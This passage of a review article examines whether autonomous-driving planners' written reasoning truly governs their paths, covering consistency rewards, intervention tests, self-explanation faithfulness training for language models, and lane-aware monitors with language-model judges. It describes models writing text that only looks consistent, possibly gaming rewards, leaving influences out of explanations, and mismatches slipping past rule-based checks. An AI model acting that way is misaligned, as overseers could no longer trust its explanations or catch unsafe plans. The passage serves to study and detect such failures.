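| Tests with swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's version passed all five checks about 4 percentage points more often than the version rewarded for matching reference explanations, a reward similar to Alpamayo-R1's reasoning reward. It passed 18 points more often than the version rewarded only for a small path error. These gains came with about 5 per cent more path error according to the paper, though the figures in the table give nearer 4 per cent.

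Most of Pinocchio's advantage over the reward based on reference explanations came from the last two checks. With Pinocchio, the path did what the justification described in 71.1 per cent of cases, compared with 64.8 per cent for the rival reward. But the description fitted the image less often, in 69.2 per cent of cases compared with 76.9 per cent.

Gemini wrote the planner's training explanations, labelled the critic's examples and also judged these results. A planner trained this way may partly learn what Gemini accepts, including Gemini's mistakes.

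Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to each image, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Pinocchio's planner both recognized the hazard in its text and planned an appropriate path in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. With so few scenes, the difference could easily be chance.

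In a scene with an added cyclist, the version trained only on path error wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking, while Pinocchio's planner braked.

### Does the text only look better?

With any of these rewards, a model may learn to write text that looks consistent with its action without changing what its decisions depend on. Scores that compare the finished text with the finished path can't rule this out, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their planner could still bypass its reasoning.

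Repeating Manalu and colleagues' interventions on the same model before and after training could answer the objection. If rewriting the stated manoeuvre changes the path more reliably after training, the text has gained influence over the car. If erasing the object mentioned in the text removes the manoeuvre from both the text and the path, the object did cause the manoeuvre. A model whose text accurately reports decisions made elsewhere in the network would fail the first test but pass the second.

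The available evidence mostly compares different models. In Manalu and colleagues' experiments, changing the meaning of the text moved the path of Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, more than that of the released Alpamayo-R1, which was not. Training may have strengthened the connection between text and path, but the models could differ in other ways. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in one scene with explanations that called for contradictory behaviour, and the path did not change. One scene is weaker evidence than averages over hundreds, but the text evidently doesn't always affect the path.

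In Foutter and colleagues' comparison, training with swapped reasoning comes closer to rewarding dependence on the text. The trained version's low consistency score doesn't show whether this worked, because the five checks don't measure dependence. *Commit2Drive* mentions another approach, in which a model called SimLingo learns to follow instructions by training on simulated alternative futures. If one scene can lead to several paths, the planner has to use the instruction to choose between them. However, a planner that follows someone else's instruction doesn't necessarily act on its own stated reason.

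Consistency rewards may also make models worse at reasoning about causes. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about causes in driving scenes, such as whether a car that went through a green light would still have gone if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model built on the same language model. The researchers attribute the gap to rewards that tie reasoning to familiar paths. This is plausible, but four matched pairs of models are too few to establish it. Alpamayo 1.5 also scored below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the gap may come from answers in the wrong format, which the scoring counted as wrong.

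### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

With language models, researchers can build an intervention into the reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the inserted word, because it changed the answer.

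Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is 1 when I = M and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no reward if it omits an insertion that changed the answer or mentions one that didn't. The researchers measure the result by calculating the correlation between I and M across a dataset in which half the insertions changed the answer. A model that mentioned 80 per cent of the influential insertions and 20 per cent of the others would score 0.6, while a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score zero.

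Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on two kinds of insertion, random words and hints such as a teacher's opinion. Their scores on new questions rose from near zero to 0.536 and 0.404 for random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 for hints. The behavior also carried over to datasets not used in training, with scores of up to 0.691.

It carried over much less well to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints. Training on hints did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limit because someone who wants to know what influenced a model usually can't tell in advance what kind of influence to look for.

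Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but still left the insertion out of their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, and the models needed the reward to learn to disclose it.

The researchers looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, but the models did not start copying large parts of the question. A harder problem is that the researchers determined before training which insertions mattered and did not update these labels. The models' answers may have shifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The paper also gives the same figures for hints, 0.664 and 0.607,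 under both kinds of training, which may be a copying error.

Success with planted hints may overstate what training can do. *Would this change your answer?* reports that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

*Would this change your answer?* builds its training data from mistakes and odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Models trained to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour got better at it on conversations from a new source and on planted hints. Training them to write full explanations gave weaker and mixed results. A full explanation could reveal the cause to someone who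 doesn't already suspect the parameter names, which a yes-or-no prediction can't do.

### Checking each plan while the car drives

Training doesn't remove every mismatch, so a second program could check each plan before the car follows it. Yu and colleagues built three such monitors and tested them on the 100 reliable explanations from their study of Alpamayo 1.5 in ordinary simulated driving. Of these explanations, 26 did not match the path. The first monitor applies fixed rules to the text and the path. The second gives the text and a list of points on the path to a judge, usually a language model. The third also gives the judge the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map, so that the judge doesn't mistake a bend in the road for a manoeuvre.

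| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | 9 | 13 |
| Points on the path | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Position in the lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Position in the lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 |
| Position in the lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 |

The fixed rules are the researchers' reconstruction of Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, and they missed 17 of the 26 mismatches. The reconstruction may differ from the original, but if the two are similar, the original reward would have given the full score to many explanations that contradicted the path. Alpamayo 1.5 may also have learned to satisfy such rules, in which case its remaining mismatches would tend to be ones the rules miss. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test a trained model with a different measure from the one used to reward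 it.

Speed is a problem for the better monitors. The model makes a new plan ten times a second, and DeepSeek typically needed 3.75 seconds to judge one. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms. The researchers did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all the unsafe paths except the two that matched their explanations. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths, so a car that braked hard at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily. In a test with a small judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the proportion of correct alarms from 58 to 88 per cent, but reduced the proportion of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

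People had already removed the unreliable explanations, but a car would have to do this itself. If the model wrongly detects a vehicle in its lane and brakes for it, the monitor raises no alarm because the text and the path agree. Yu and colleagues also worked from recordings, so they don't know whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

A check can change the action as well as flag a mismatch. Yu and colleagues describe a robot arm, built by Wu and colleagues, that proposes several movements, simulates each one and carries out one that fits its written plan. The text then affects the action even if the network that proposed the movements ignored it. *Commit2Drive* notes that rewards only encourage consistency, and that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the driving model. Such a program could prevent a car from accelerating after it has written that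 it will stop for a pedestrian, but it could not guarantee that the pedestrian was the reason the model decided to stop.
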